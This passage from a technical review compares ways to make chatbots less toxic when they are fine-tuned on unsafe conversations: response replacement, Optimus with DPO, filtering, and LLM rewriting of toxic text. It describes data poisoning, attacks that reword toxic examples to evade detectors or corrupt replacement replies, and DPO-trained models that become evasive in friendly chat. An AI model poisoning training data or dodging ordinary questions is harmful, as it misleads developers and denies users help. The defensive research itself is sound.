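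The test treats the samples as independent, but the chatbots probably answered the same 50 messages. If so, a paired test would be better, and its result would depend on how many messages got unsafe replies from both chatbots. $p$ would be between about 0.008 and 0.02 for 9 unsafe replies against 1, and between about 0.06 and 0.27 for 9 against 4.

So there is reasonable evidence that BM25 editing made the chatbot safer. SBERT editing may have done so too, but that result could easily be chance. These counts also don't show that BM25 is the safer of the two methods, although Ajayi and colleagues describe the BM25 chatbot as safer than the SBERT one.

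### Missing comparisons

Even if the improvement is real, the experiment can't show that replacement caused it, because deleting the unsafe pairs might have worked just as well. Ajayi and colleagues decided against filtering because it shrinks the dataset, but this objection is weak here because one of the four friendly datasets alone has more than 140,000 utterances, which would have left the chatbot plenty to learn from. A filtered version would have taken little compute to train and would have shown whether the retrieved replies added anything, while a version with randomly chosen safe replies would have shown whether the search mattered.

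The experiment also lacks a chatbot trained only on the friendly datasets. Sun and colleagues had tested the smallest standard BlenderBot on DiaSafety's contexts, using their own classifiers to judge its replies. About 15% of the replies were unsafe in context, and another 9% were openly unsafe. The Galway chatbot trained on unedited data gave unsafe replies 18% of the time. The two tests used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they provide no evidence that the unsafe replies in DiaSafety had made the chatbot worse. If they hadn't, then the edited versions were teaching an already somewhat unsafe chatbot to behave better rather than preventing damage, and that is perhaps more useful.

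The test contexts came from the same dataset as the training contexts, with the same sources and five categories. Nobody tried to provoke the chatbots, and each test was a single message, although Meta's crowdworkers had become better at eliciting offensive replies as a conversation went on. The experiment used one small model. Today's models are far larger and have had much more safety training, so the result is weak evidence of how they would respond to the same edit.

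All the data was in English. The method depends on a classifier, and one trained only on English can perform badly in other languages. In *Cross-Lingual Transfer and Multilingual Learning for Detecting Harmful Behaviour*, a later paper from the group, Ajayi, Arcan and Buitelaar (2024) machine-translated DiaSafety into Yorùbá, Hausa and Amharic. A classifier trained only on the English version caught 17% of the unsafe pairs in Yorùbá and 8% in Hausa, and in Amharic it flagged almost everything, safe or not. The best classifier trained on all four languages caught roughly 80% of the unsafe pairs in each. The translations were rough, especially into Yorùbá, and the test data came from the same translation software, so real conversations may be harder to classify.

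That paper deals with detection and doesn't replace any responses. The group's 2025 paper, on how people from different countries label DiaSafety, doesn't repeat the editing experiment either. The lead author's interests still include automatic methods of creating safe dialogue datasets, according to the profile page *Tunde Ajayi* at the Insight Research Ireland Centre for Data Analytics in Galway.

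### Harmless but irrelevant

The chatbot trained on BM25's replacements gave the fewest unsafe replies, but the replies in its training dataset were the least relevant. Whether this counts as a success depends on whether harmless but irrelevant replies are acceptable.

One way to answer is to count only pairs that are both safe and relevant. The paper doesn't report this number, but we can work out limits from the ratings. Rater 1 judged 36 of the 50 original pairs safe and 49 relevant, so at least 35 were both. Of the BM25 pairs, rater 1 judged 44 safe but only 35 relevant, so at most 35 were both. By this standard, rater 1's ratings show no gain from BM25 editing, because it replaced unsafe replies with irrelevant ones. With SBERT, at least 41 pairs were both safe and relevant. For all three raters, the lowest possible count for SBERT is higher than the highest possible count for the original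 pairs.

The relevance ratings cover only the datasets. Ajayi and colleagues print just a few examples of the chatbots' replies, which suggest that the problem carried over. When a user called someone stupid in an argument about an iPhone, the BM25 chatbot said it was sorry to hear that and asked, "do you think she will learn to read someday?" The researchers describe this as harmless but unrelated to the message, and they warn that such replies could make people give up on the conversation. The SBERT chatbot said it didn't understand and asked whether the user meant the iPhone X. Xu and colleagues had addressed this risk by asking raters which chatbot they would rather talk to, and a similar question would have been useful here.

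For some messages, a reply that misses the point is unsafe. In another printed example, a 22-year-old writes about wanting to die and asks if anyone else feels the same. The chatbot trained on the original data answers that it thinks of that all the time. The BM25 chatbot says it doesn't know what the user means. The SBERT chatbot says it is sorry to hear it and hopes the user feels better soon. The Galway raters' definition of unsafe covered toxicity, agreement with toxicity and specialist advice, and the BM25 reply is none of these. But under the guidelines Sun and colleagues gave their crowdworkers, "totally ignoring or underplaying the user's extremely negative mental state" is harmful. By that rule the BM25 reply is harmful and the SBERT reply is doubtful. The raters found one unsafe reply among the BM25 chatbot's 50, but they might have found several if they had used the dataset's own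 definition.

In the group's 2025 paper, *DIASAFETY-CC*, Ajayi, Arcan and Buitelaar asked three volunteers from Nigeria and three from India to relabel the 1,095 pairs in the DiaSafety test set and give their reasons. A pair counted as unsafe if at least three of the six said so. By this rule 959 pairs were unsafe, compared with 501 under the original labels. The published agreement figures imply that about 475 of the 594 pairs originally labelled safe were now counted as unsafe.

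Some of these replies had medical content, and the new raters rejected them even when the bot admitted it was unsure. Others were polite replies to a user who had sworn or said something bigoted. The raters objected that the bot had let the remark pass, which they took as agreement. The six volunteers can't represent two countries and often disagreed with each other, and the rule counted every tie as unsafe, which raised the total. Still, the Galway method draws all its replacements from replies of this kind. If these raters are right, many of the replies in its pool were unsafe even in the conversations they came from.

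## Optimus: replacing toxic responses when the detector misses many of them

The classifier missed about half of the unsafe pairs in the sample that the Galway raters checked, and the missed pairs went into training unedited. Cheruvu and colleagues, at Virginia Tech and the University of Texas at San Antonio, designed a method for this situation, first called TuneShield and later Optimus. They consider a company that fine-tunes a chatbot on untrusted conversations. An attacker may have planted toxic examples in them (data poisoning), or the conversations may simply come from Reddit. The company doesn't know how much toxicity the data contains or what kind, and its detector is imperfect.

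Optimus replaces the toxic responses that the detector finds, fine-tunes the model on the result, and then trains it again to prefer the replacements to the originals. In the main experiment, this nearly always made a LLaMA-2 chatbot less toxic than the same chatbot trained on clean data, even with detectors that missed 36% to 48% of the toxic pairs. The researchers claim that Optimus can tolerate an 85% loss of recall, but this is true only for some kinds of toxicity.

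### Finding and replacing the toxic responses

The researchers' detector was LLaMA-2-Chat, a chatbot that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. They showed it each pair as a conversation between two users and asked whether it was safe to write the next turn. They compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as its answer, and flagged the pair if "no" was above 0.5. This method needs no labelled examples, so the company doesn't have to know in advance what kind of toxicity to look for.

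The 13-billion-parameter version caught 86% of offensive pairs, and the 7-billion version caught 83% of pairs that are toxic only in context. OpenAI's moderation service caught 55% of the offensive pairs and 64% of those toxic only in context, and Perspective API caught 52% and 56%. Bigger models were not always better detectors, since the 70-billion version caught only 73% and 68%.

The LLaMA-2 detectors in the experiment wrongly flagged 2% to 3% of harmless pairs, but all the harmless pairs came from PersonaChat, a collection of friendly conversations between crowdworkers. A patient answer to a hateful message would be a harder test. The detectors classify each pair as a whole, so they might flag such an answer because of the message before it, as Meta's method did.

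For each flagged pair, the researchers kept the context and replaced the response with either a stock reply or a contextual one. The stock reply was the apology that Xu and colleagues had used for BlenderBot. For contextual replies, the researchers gave LLaMA-2-Chat the context and asked for an empathetic, non-judgemental answer. If a user asks about legalising hate crimes, for example, the contextual reply declines to promote hate and offers to discuss something else.

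### Training the model to prefer the replacement

After ordinary fine-tuning on the edited data, the last stage uses only the pairs that the detector caught, and it uses both the toxic response and its replacement. The technique is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback. Normally a person or another model has to compare two answers and pick the better one. In Optimus the replacement always wins. Training maximises

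$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{safe}}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{safe}}\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{toxic}}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{toxic}}\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

where

- $x$ is the context, $y_{\text{safe}}$ the replacement and $y_{\text{toxic}}$ the original response;
- $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to a response;
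- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the reference model gives to it, the reference model being a frozen copy of the chatbot from before this stage;
- $\beta$ sets how much a change in probability counts;
- $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1;
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the flagged pairs.

At the start, the model and the reference model are identical, so both logarithms are zero, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5, and the value for each pair is $\log 0.5$, or about −0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the replacement and halves that of the toxic response. The ratio of the first probability to the second then grows by a factor of 4, whose logarithm is 1.39. With $\beta=0.3$, the setting Cheruvu and colleagues give for LLaMA-2, the bracket is 0.42, $\sigma$ is 0.60, and the value rises to −0.51.

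Rafailov and colleagues show that a pair affects the parameters more when the model favours the wrong response more strongly. The pair's gradient is weighted by $\sigma$ of minus the bracket, and this weight starts at 0.5. Once training has made the replacement 100 times more likely relative to the response it replaces, the weight has fallen to 0.20 if $\beta$ is 0.3, but only to 0.39 if $\beta$ is 0.1. A smaller $\beta$ therefore lets the model move further from the reference model before the weight becomes small.

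The formula depends only on the gap in likelihood between the two responses, so its value also rises when both become less likely, as long as the toxic one's likelihood falls further. This is one way DPO can damage a model's ordinary conversation.

### The experiment

Cheruvu and colleagues fine-tuned three base models: BART, with 140 million parameters, a 400-million version of BlenderBot, and the 7-billion LLaMA-2-Chat. They made two toxic datasets by mixing toxic pairs into PersonaChat:

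- The offensive dataset had 40,000 pairs, of which 12,000 (30%) contained insults, hate, threats and the like. These came from Reddit, the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data and DiaSafety.
- The context-dependent dataset had 22,000 pairs, of which 2,200 (10%) came from three DiaSafety categories: toxicity agreement, biased opinion and risk ignorance.

Each trained chatbot answered 1,000 toxic contexts and 1,000 harmless ones, and a classifier graded the answers for toxicity. The response toxicity rate for harmless contexts was close to zero, so the rates below are for toxic contexts. The aim was a rate no higher than that of the same model trained on PersonaChat alone.

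For LLaMA-2 on offensive data, that target was 8.8%. Training on the toxic data without any defence gave a rate of 50.8%. The table shows the rate after each treatment for each detector used to flag the pairs.

| Treatment (offensive data) | LLaMA-2 detector | OpenAI moderation | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 28.2% | 38.0% | 29.0% |
| Stock replies | 0.9% | 7.3% | 1.9% |
| Contextual replies | 7.1% | 27.5% | 14.9% |
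| Stock replies, then DPO | 0.2% | 2.8% | 0.8% |
| Contextual replies, then DPO | 1.2% | 15.4% | 6.2% |

On context-dependent data, the target was 13.1% and the rate without a defence was 59.6%.

| Treatment (context-dependent data) | LLaMA-2 detector | OpenAI moderation | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 44.1% | 53.0% | 51.7% |
| Stock replies | 6.5% | 14.4% | 13.7% |
| Contextual replies | 7.6% | 19.5% | 16.9% |
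| Stock replies, then DPO | 3.0% | 6.8% | 8.2% |
| Contextual replies, then DPO | 3.2% | 9.7% | 7.7% |

The full method met the target in 11 of 12 cases. It failed when OpenAI's service was used with contextual replies on offensive data, where 15.4% of answers were still toxic.

The two smaller models were easier to repair. BART's rate on context-dependent data was 79.8% without a defence and 52.1% after filtering. Replacement with either kind of reply brought it to zero when the LLaMA-2 detector flagged the responses. Even with the weaker detectors, replacement alone brought both small models below their targets, so the researchers tried DPO only on LLaMA-2.

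### Why replacement beat filtering

Suppose a detector catches 70% of the 12,000 toxic pairs in the offensive dataset. The 3,600 it misses stay in the data whether the company filters or replaces. Filtering deletes the other 8,400. Nearly all the remaining pairs are friendly chat, so almost every hostile message left in the training data still has a toxic answer. Replacement leaves the same 3,600 toxic answers but gives the other 8,400 hostile messages safe ones. Toxic answers then make up about 30% of the answers to hostile messages, instead of nearly all of them.

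The results fit this explanation. Judging by the LLaMA-2 detector's recall, filtering removed about 1,830 of the 2,200 toxic pairs in the context-dependent data. The roughly 370 that remained were less than 2% of the training data, yet the chatbot gave toxic answers to 44.1% of the toxic contexts.

Replacement could even make the chatbot less toxic than training on clean data did. PersonaChat contains few hostile messages, so a chatbot trained on it has few examples of how to answer them. The edited dataset contains thousands of hostile messages with safe answers. A developer with clean data might want to add such examples too.

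This also means the experiment was unusually favourable to replacement. In real Reddit conversations, some people answer hostile messages politely. A filter that kept those answers would leave the model with safe examples to learn from, so the gap between filtering and replacement would probably be smaller.

Recall doesn't fully predict the results either. On offensive data, Perspective API missed about 5,700 toxic pairs and the LLaMA-2 detector about 1,700, but filtering with either gave almost the same rate, 29.0% and 28.2% respectively. Perhaps Perspective catches the bluntest insults, which are also the ones the grading classifier recognises best.

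*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested filtering on a newer model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with harmful requests rather than insults. A detector filtered a dataset made up entirely of harmful examples before fine-tuning. When the detector missed 3% of the examples, the model gave safe answers to 79% of harmful test requests. When a different detector missed 18%, the model answered 56% safely, and without any filter it answered 3% safely.

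In another of their experiments, the training data was nine parts maths problems, one part harmful examples and one part safe examples. A model trained with plain fine-tuning on the whole mixture answered 89.5% of the harmful requests safely. A method that discarded the worst-rated fifth of the user's data, but added no safe examples, reached only 15.8%. The safe examples didn't replace the harmful ones in the same contexts, but the comparison supports the idea that adding safe answers can matter more than deleting harmful ones.

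Filtering alone may still be nearly enough if the filter is very good. In one test in *GradShield* (2026), fine-tuning on data that contained harmful examples raised the success rate of harmful requests from 4% to 100%, and filtering the data first kept it at 7%. Replacement has the greatest advantage over filtering when a developer can't count on such a filter.

### Stock or contextual replies

In 11 of the 12 comparisons on LLaMA-2, stock replies led to less toxicity than contextual ones. The difference was largest with OpenAI's service on offensive data, where toxicity before DPO was 7.3% with stock replies and 27.5% with contextual ones. One likely reason is that thousands of copies of one apology all raise the probability of the same words, so the model learns to use it for almost any hostile message. Contextual replies all differ, so each one has a weaker effect on what the model learns.

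Cheruvu and colleagues regard the extra toxicity as a minor drawback of replies that suit the conversation. They measured coherence with GRADE, an automatic score from 0 to 1 for how well a reply fits its context. Before DPO, models trained on contextual replies scored at least as well as those trained on stock replies in 17 of 18 comparisons. With LLaMA-2, the scores differed by at most 0.02.

However, the researchers computed these scores on harmless contexts. A chatbot that apologises only to hostile users wouldn't score any lower, so the scores can't show whether contextual replies are better in response to hostile messages, where the two kinds of reply differ. To find out, people would have to rate the replies to those messages, as Meta's raters did when they compared answers to a user's objection.

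### What DPO adds, and what it costs

DPO helped most where replacement had worked worst. With Perspective's flags and contextual replies, it cut the rate on offensive data from 14.9% to 6.2%. But it was a poor substitute for replacement. When the researchers used DPO without first replacing responses in the fine-tuning data, the rate on context-dependent data was 30.9%, compared with 7.6% for replacement alone and 3.2% for both.

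The DPO stage never sees the toxic pairs that the detector missed, so it can reduce the damage from them only if what the model learns from the detected pairs generalises. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, examined how DPO changed four models internally, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. It hardly changed the parameters, but it slightly shifted the activity of neurons throughout the network. Just over half of the neurons moved away from toxicity, while the rest moved towards it. The 256 neurons most closely associated with toxic language accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of the reduction in toxicity.

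A change this widespread could plausibly affect toxic replies that were never in the training pairs, but it did not eliminate toxicity. On prompts chosen to provoke extreme toxicity, Llama-3.1-8B's average toxicity score fell from 0.50 to 0.24 and Mistral-7B's from 0.51 to 0.19.

DPO also made LLaMA-2 worse at predicting ordinary conversation. On offensive data with the LLaMA-2 detector and contextual replies, perplexity was 4.82 before DPO and 6.22 after, compared with 4.27 for the chatbot trained on clean data, though the coherence score didn't fall.

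A developer can reduce toxicity further by accepting higher perplexity. In one series of runs on context-dependent data, increasing DPO from one pass to three reduced the toxicity rate from 15.7% to 7.5% and raised perplexity from 5.71 to 6.05. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.3 to 0.1 had a similar effect. With a learning rate ten times lower, the toxicity rate after three passes was 18.9%, higher than the 16.9% reported for the same setting before any DPO. Differences of two or three points in the tables above may therefore be noise.

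The whole procedure took about four hours on two A100 GPUs for the 22,000 context-dependent pairs, including 1.25 hours to write the contextual replies. Ordinary fine-tuning took 1.2 hours.

### How much the detector can miss

The commercial detectors were much better at some kinds of context-dependent toxicity than others.

| Category | Caught by OpenAI moderation | Caught by Perspective API |
|---|---|---|
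| Biased opinion | 84% | 51% |
| Toxicity agreement | 70% | 84% |
| Risk ignorance | 37% | 20% |

Replies that dismiss a user's thoughts of self-harm often contain no offensive words, which may be why both services missed most of the risk-ignorance examples. With OpenAI's flags and contextual replies, the LLaMA-2 chatbot gave toxic answers to 34% of the risk-ignorance contexts before DPO and 20% after it. With Perspective's flags, the rates were 32% and 19%. The overall rates after DPO, 9.7% and 7.7%, are below the target of 13.1%, but the rates for risk ignorance are about twice as high, and a bad answer may do the most harm in that category.

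Cheruvu and colleagues then reduced their detector's recall to between 15% and 45% in one category at a time, leaving the other two unchanged, and ran the full method with contextual replies.

| Recall in the weakened category | Biased opinion | Toxicity agreement | Risk ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 10.4% | 28.3% | 8.2% |
| 35% | 12.9% | 28.7% | 9.6% |
| 25% | 13.9% | 37.6% | 8.3% |
| 15% | 13.6% | 46.0% | 9.8% |

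The researchers conclude that Optimus can tolerate "up to 85% Recall degradation" in a single category. This is fair for biased opinion and risk ignorance, where the rates stay close to 13.1% or below it, but not for toxicity agreement. There the rate is 46% at 15% recall, and it is still more than twice the target at 45% recall. They note that 46% is lower than the rate of about 60% without a defence, but a company could hardly release a chatbot with that rate.

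They attribute the exception to the size of the category. The published averages imply that toxicity agreement made up about 44% of the test contexts, against 29% for biased opinion and 27% for risk ignorance. If the training data had the same mix, a detector with 15% recall would miss about 820 examples of toxicity agreement and 540 of biased opinion. Size may not be the whole explanation, because that is only 1.5 times as many examples, while the rate is more than three times as high. People also tend to agree with each other in friendly conversation, so PersonaChat may itself teach a chatbot to go along with whatever the user says. A model with that habit would need few toxic examples to learn to agree with something hateful.

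The 85% miss rate also applied to only one category at a time, and the detector kept its normal recall in the others. On the same assumption about the mix, its overall recall was still about 64% when the weakened category was biased opinion or risk ignorance, and about 53% when it was toxicity agreement. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if a detector missed 85% of all toxic responses.

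### What the rates leave out

The precision-tuned classifier that graded the chatbots' answers had a recall of about 60%. If it missed the same share of toxic answers from every chatbot, the rates would stay in the same order, but a reported 7.1% would be nearer 12%, and the 8.8% target would be nearer 15%.

However, the grader may not miss the same share of toxic replies for every chatbot. The researchers trained it on the same kinds of toxicity they had planted. A chatbot trained on edited data has learned its toxicity mainly from examples that a detector missed, which are likely to be subtler. In Galway, the classifier missed every unsafe answer from the two chatbots trained on edited data. The stock and contextual results also come from slightly different graders, since Cheruvu and colleagues retrained the grader with contextual replies before using it on models trained on such replies.

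Optimus is explicitly not meant to remove toxicity inherited from the base model or to preserve the base model's safety training, so its target is rather easy to meet. Meta had trained LLaMA-2-Chat to be safe, but after fine-tuning only on friendly chat, it gave toxic answers to 8.8% of the offensive contexts, compared with 4.6% for BlenderBot and 2.5% for BART. Some of LLaMA-2-Chat's toxic answers may be due to fine-tuning weakening its safety training, which Peng and colleagues note can happen even with harmless data.

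The researchers also tested attackers who know about the defence. Toxic examples reworded to fool the detector barely reduced its recall, and the full method with stock replies kept the rates at 0.2% for offensive data and 1.8% for context-dependent data. An attack that corrupted the replacement replies was more successful, with a rate of 17.3% after the defence, higher than the clean-data rate of any model in the experiment. Unlike stock replies, contextual replies carry this risk because a language model writes them in response to text that the attacker may have supplied.

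### Newer models and newer defences

LLaMA-2-Chat dates from 2023. Later experiments use newer models but test other defences, mostly against harmful requests. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026), for example, compares defences on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-3.5-4B and Qwen-3.5-9B after mixing harmful pairs into the fine-tuning data. Researchers still run such tests, which suggests that newer models remain vulnerable to this kind of data, but the tests don't show how well response editing would protect them.

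*Safety Anchor* (2026) reports how well several defences work as the share of harmful data grows. With plain fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B had a harmful score of 66.5 when 5% of the data was harmful and 70.5 when 30% was (lower is better), so a filter that reduces the harmful share from 30% to 5% might achieve very little. The score for Lisa, which alternates between training on safe data and on the user's data, rose from 26.3 to 45.0. The best method in the comparison, SBR, stayed between 5.4 and 6.5.

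Several of the newer methods change how much a model learns from each example and leave the text alone. *Antibody* (2026) gives suspected harmful examples less weight during fine-tuning. Peng and colleagues work on pieces of a response. Their method runs a detector on the response as it unfolds, and the loss for each token is

$$V\cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}+(1-V)\cdot\lambda\cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

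where $V$ is the detector's estimate, from 0 to 1, that the response is safe so far. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those of the original, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this restraint. The model imitates the safe parts of a response and stays close to its old behaviour in the unsafe parts. With Ben's answer about the burnt rice, this could in principle keep the advice to soak the pan and drop the insult, which neither filtering nor a stock reply can do.

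On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the method raised the share of safe answers to 89%, compared with 79% for filtering with the same detector. Switching to a detector that missed more examples lowered the share by 23 points for filtering and 4 points for this method. It also worked on models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Granite 3.3 families. But it relies on the original model being safe. Staying close to a base model that already insults people doesn't help, whereas a replacement response gives the model a better example to learn from.

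All of these methods need some signal of which text is harmful, and an attacker can try to hide that signal. An, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* that detectors miss much more harmful material when it sits inside otherwise harmless examples. To counter this, they adapt the DPO objective to act on single tokens during ordinary fine-tuning.

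### Keeping toxic replies as examples of what not to say

Optimus uses each flagged response as a negative example during DPO. Other methods also use toxic responses as negative examples, but don't write replacements for them. In *Adversarial DPO*, Kim and Lee (2024) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on ordinary conversations and about 8,000 conversations from the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data that ended in an unsafe reply. They marked the unsafe conversations so that the model could later produce toxic replies on request. The fine-tuned model then wrote two normal replies and one toxic reply for each new context, and a larger Llama 2 chatbot chose the better normal reply. The training objective adds a second comparison to the one in DPO, which rewards the model for making the chosen reply more likely and the toxic reply less likely.

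GPT-4 judged each model's replies to 772 contexts from the adversarial test set. The last column gives the share of evasive replies in ordinary, friendly conversation.

| Training | Toxic | Evasive | Coherent | Evasive in friendly chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning without toxic data | 4.7% | 35.1% | 86.0% | 9.4% |
| The same, then DPO | 0.1% | 56.0% | 91.5% | 23.7% |
| Fine-tuning with marked toxic data | 13.3% | 31.7% | 73.8% | 2.2% |
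| The same, then DPO | 0.2% | 41.5% | 89.8% | 10.9% |
| The same, then Adversarial DPO | 1.2% | 33.9% | 92.6% | 2.7% |

Ordinary DPO nearly eliminated toxicity, but it made the model dodge more questions, even in friendly chat. Adversarial DPO left the model about as forthcoming as before, but produced roughly nine toxic replies in 772 instead of one or two. Kim and Lee trained each model only once, and GPT-4's judgements agreed only moderately with people's, so small differences in the table are unreliable. The rise in evasiveness under ordinary DPO is large enough to take seriously, and it is a reason to measure evasiveness for Optimus too, because Optimus's toxicity rates count an evasive answer as a success. Kim and Lee warn that someone could misuse adversarial DPO, because its intermediate model can produce toxic replies on request.

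The Cringe loss, which Meta's researchers introduced after BlenderBot 3, compares each unwanted token with a likely alternative. Adolphs and colleagues tested it against an older technique, unlikelihood training, in which the loss for an unwanted token with probability $p$ is $-\log(1-p)$. If $p$ is 0.01, this loss is only 0.01, so training changes the model little. But a token with a probability of 0.01 can still be one of the most likely, because there are tens of thousands of tokens. The Cringe loss is 0.69 whenever the unwanted token and the alternative have equal scores, even if both probabilities are small. After one round of training, 94.5% of the model's replies to toxic comments were safe with the Cringe loss, compared with 86.7% with unlikelihood training.

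Cheruvu and colleagues didn't test Optimus against either method, reasoning that both need labelled toxic data and Optimus doesn't. But Optimus's detector flags thousands of responses that could serve as negative examples. Training on those with the Cringe loss would show whether writing replacements is worth the effort. The closest evidence is the run that skipped the replacement step and went straight to DPO, with a rate of 30.9%. That run still used the replacements as the preferred answers in DPO, so it doesn't show what negative examples could achieve alone.

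## Rewriting toxic text with a language model: two experiments from 2025 and 2026

Replacing Ben's answer about the burnt rice loses his advice to soak the pan, but rewriting it could remove the insult and keep the advice.

Such losses add up across a whole dataset. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz, 2024) studied 5 million US political tweets. Deleting the toxic ones changed the mix of content about as much as deleting 4 of 67 topics at random, partly because people often discuss certain topics in toxic language. Having a language model rephrase the toxic tweets instead reduced toxicity and changed the mix less.

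Two research groups have since trained models on text that a language model rewrote. A team at Google DeepMind used messages from the forum 4chan, and Shao and colleagues, at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, used hate speech. The DeepMind team rewrote both the messages and the replies to them, and the hate speech consisted of single statements without replies, so neither experiment is response editing in the strict sense.

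### Rewriting 4chan with Gemini

AI developers are running short of public text to train on, and they avoid much other text because it contains private information or abuse. In *Generative Data Refinement*, Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025) proposed making such text usable by having a language model rewrite it. The model should turn each text $x$ into a text $y$ that meets some criterion, such as not being toxic, while keeping the distance $\Delta(x,y)$ between the two as small as possible. In practice, the researchers ask for this in a prompt and don't calculate the distance.

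For the toxicity test, they sampled 100,000 discussions from /pol/, 4chan's politics board, which is notorious for racist and sexist posts. They took one message and one reply from each. They then prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro to list any true facts in each pair, turn each fact into a quiz question with a short answer, and rewrite both messages in neutral language. They told it to keep as much detail as possible, add no opinions and preserve the "colloquial flavor".

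The mean Perspective score fell from 0.19 to 0.13. For comparison, the researchers had Gemini generate 100,000 conversations from scratch, and these scored 0.14. It's odd that rewritten arguments about Brexit and immigration scored slightly lower than invented conversations about things like geocaching and old printers. A likely reason is that Gemini's rewrites are very formal. In one example, a poster insults two others and tells them to go and study, and the rewrite reads "I would suggest further research on electric motor theory."

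Very different datasets can have a mean of 0.13. If all 100 texts in a sample score 0.13, probably few of them are toxic. If 95 score 0.09 and the other five score 0.9, the mean is still 0.13, but those five are very likely toxic and could teach a model a good deal of toxic language. The original mean of 0.19 is low for such an abusive board, which suggests that low-scoring texts are offsetting many toxic ones.

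The rewritten messages were as varied as the originals. Jiang and colleagues compared pairs of texts with ROUGE-2, which measures how many two-word sequences they share. The average score was 0.0037 for the original messages, 0.0038 for the rewritten ones and 0.012 for the invented conversations. This is a reason for developers who want varied training data to rewrite real conversations instead of asking a model to invent them.

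### What the model learned from the rewritten messages

Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model, Gemini Flash 8B, on the rewritten pairs and gave it 5,000 of the quiz questions. It answered 92% correctly, better than before the fine-tuning.

The quiz is a weak test of what rewriting preserves. Gemini wrote the questions and the rewrites in the same response and was instructed to keep the facts it had just listed, so any fact it overlooked was missing from the quiz too. Many questions, such as which restaurant serves the Grand Slam menu (Denny's), need no knowledge of 4chan. Some of the answers are poor, such as "Africa" for where multinational mining companies operate.

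A better test would compare this model with one trained on the unedited messages. The researchers give no figures for that comparison in the 4chan experiment, but they made a similar one in another experiment, on private information. They invented 10,000 companies, treated the name of each incoming chief executive as private, and trained models on different versions of the data. A model trained on the raw data correctly answered 32% of questions about public facts and 26% of those about private ones. A model trained on Gemini's rewritten version answered 0% of the private questions, but it also answered only 25% of the public ones, about a fifth fewer than the first model.

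The fine-tuned model also sounded more human. Gemini 1.5 Pro, used to detect AI-written replies, missed 4% of those from the original Flash 8B and 31% of those from the fine-tuned one. The fine-tuned model had apparently learned some of the posters' style, which makes it more important to know whether it had also learned their hostility. According to the paper's introduction, models trained on the refined data don't leak toxic content, but neither the main experiments nor the appendices include a measurement of how toxic this model's replies are.

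The dataset's low score can't replace that measurement, because Flash 8B may have kept toxic behavior from its earlier training. Gemini had also cleaned up the messages being answered, so the model was trained on few polite replies to abuse, the kind of example that probably helped replacement in Optimus.

Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026), in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, measured the toxicity of both the rewritten data and the model trained on it, and found the model's output far more toxic. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct continue prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups, many of them hateful without being rude. The model then rewrote any continuation it classified as toxic, and the researchers used DPO to train it to prefer the rewrites to the originals. Perspective classed 0.01% of the rewrites as toxic, but 20.0% of the trained model's continuations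 of test prompts were toxic, down from 39.5% before training.

### How HSPD rewrites hate speech

Shao and colleagues used their method, Hierarchical Semantic-Preserving Detoxification (HSPD), on a dataset of hate speech about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. They rewrote the text with Qwen2.5-3B, a much smaller model than Gemini 1.5 Pro. They prompted it to turn harmful content into "legal and reasonable content" that conforms to human values, and gave it one example, in which "this is a terrible fact" becomes "this is a bad fact".

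The prompt also supplied the opening words of the model's answer, which announced the result. This probably makes refusals less likely, because the model is continuing an answer in which it has already agreed to help. Refusals can be a serious obstacle. *Text Detoxification* reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 278 times when asked to rewrite 671 toxic sentences without being shown any examples.

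While the rewriter works, HSPD suppresses words that a second model favours. The second model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, is small, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the hate speech itself. (Such a helper could also do harm in the wrong hands.) At each step, HSPD measures the distance $\delta$ between the two models' probabilities for the next token and converts it into a strength between 0 and 1:

$$\alpha=\frac{\ln(1+\delta)}{1+\ln(1+\delta)}$$

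It then picks out the tokens that the toxic model favours most strongly relative to the rewriter. The number of tokens is $\alpha$ times the size of the vocabulary, with a minimum of 10 and a maximum of half the vocabulary. For each of these tokens $w$, it lowers the rewriter's raw score $s(w)$:

$$s'(w)=s(w)-\alpha\,\lvert s_{\text{toxic}}(w)\rvert$$

Suppose $\delta$ is 0.5, so $\alpha$ is about 0.29. The rewriter gives "clown" a raw score of 5.0 and "friend" 4.5, which makes "clown" 1.6 times as likely. The toxic model gives "clown" a score of 8, so HSPD subtracts 0.29 × 8, or 2.3, from the rewriter's score for "clown". This lowers it to 2.7 and makes "friend" about six times as likely as "clown".

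The size of the subtraction is partly arbitrary. Adding the same constant to all of the toxic model's scores would leave its probabilities unchanged but change how much HSPD subtracts. This step is called Soft Contrastive Decoding, after an older technique, contrastive decoding, which rules out every token to which the larger model assigns a low probability and applies the smaller model's scores to the rest. Shao and colleagues wanted a gentler version because the older one can produce incoherent rewrites.

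### Choosing among eighteen rewrites

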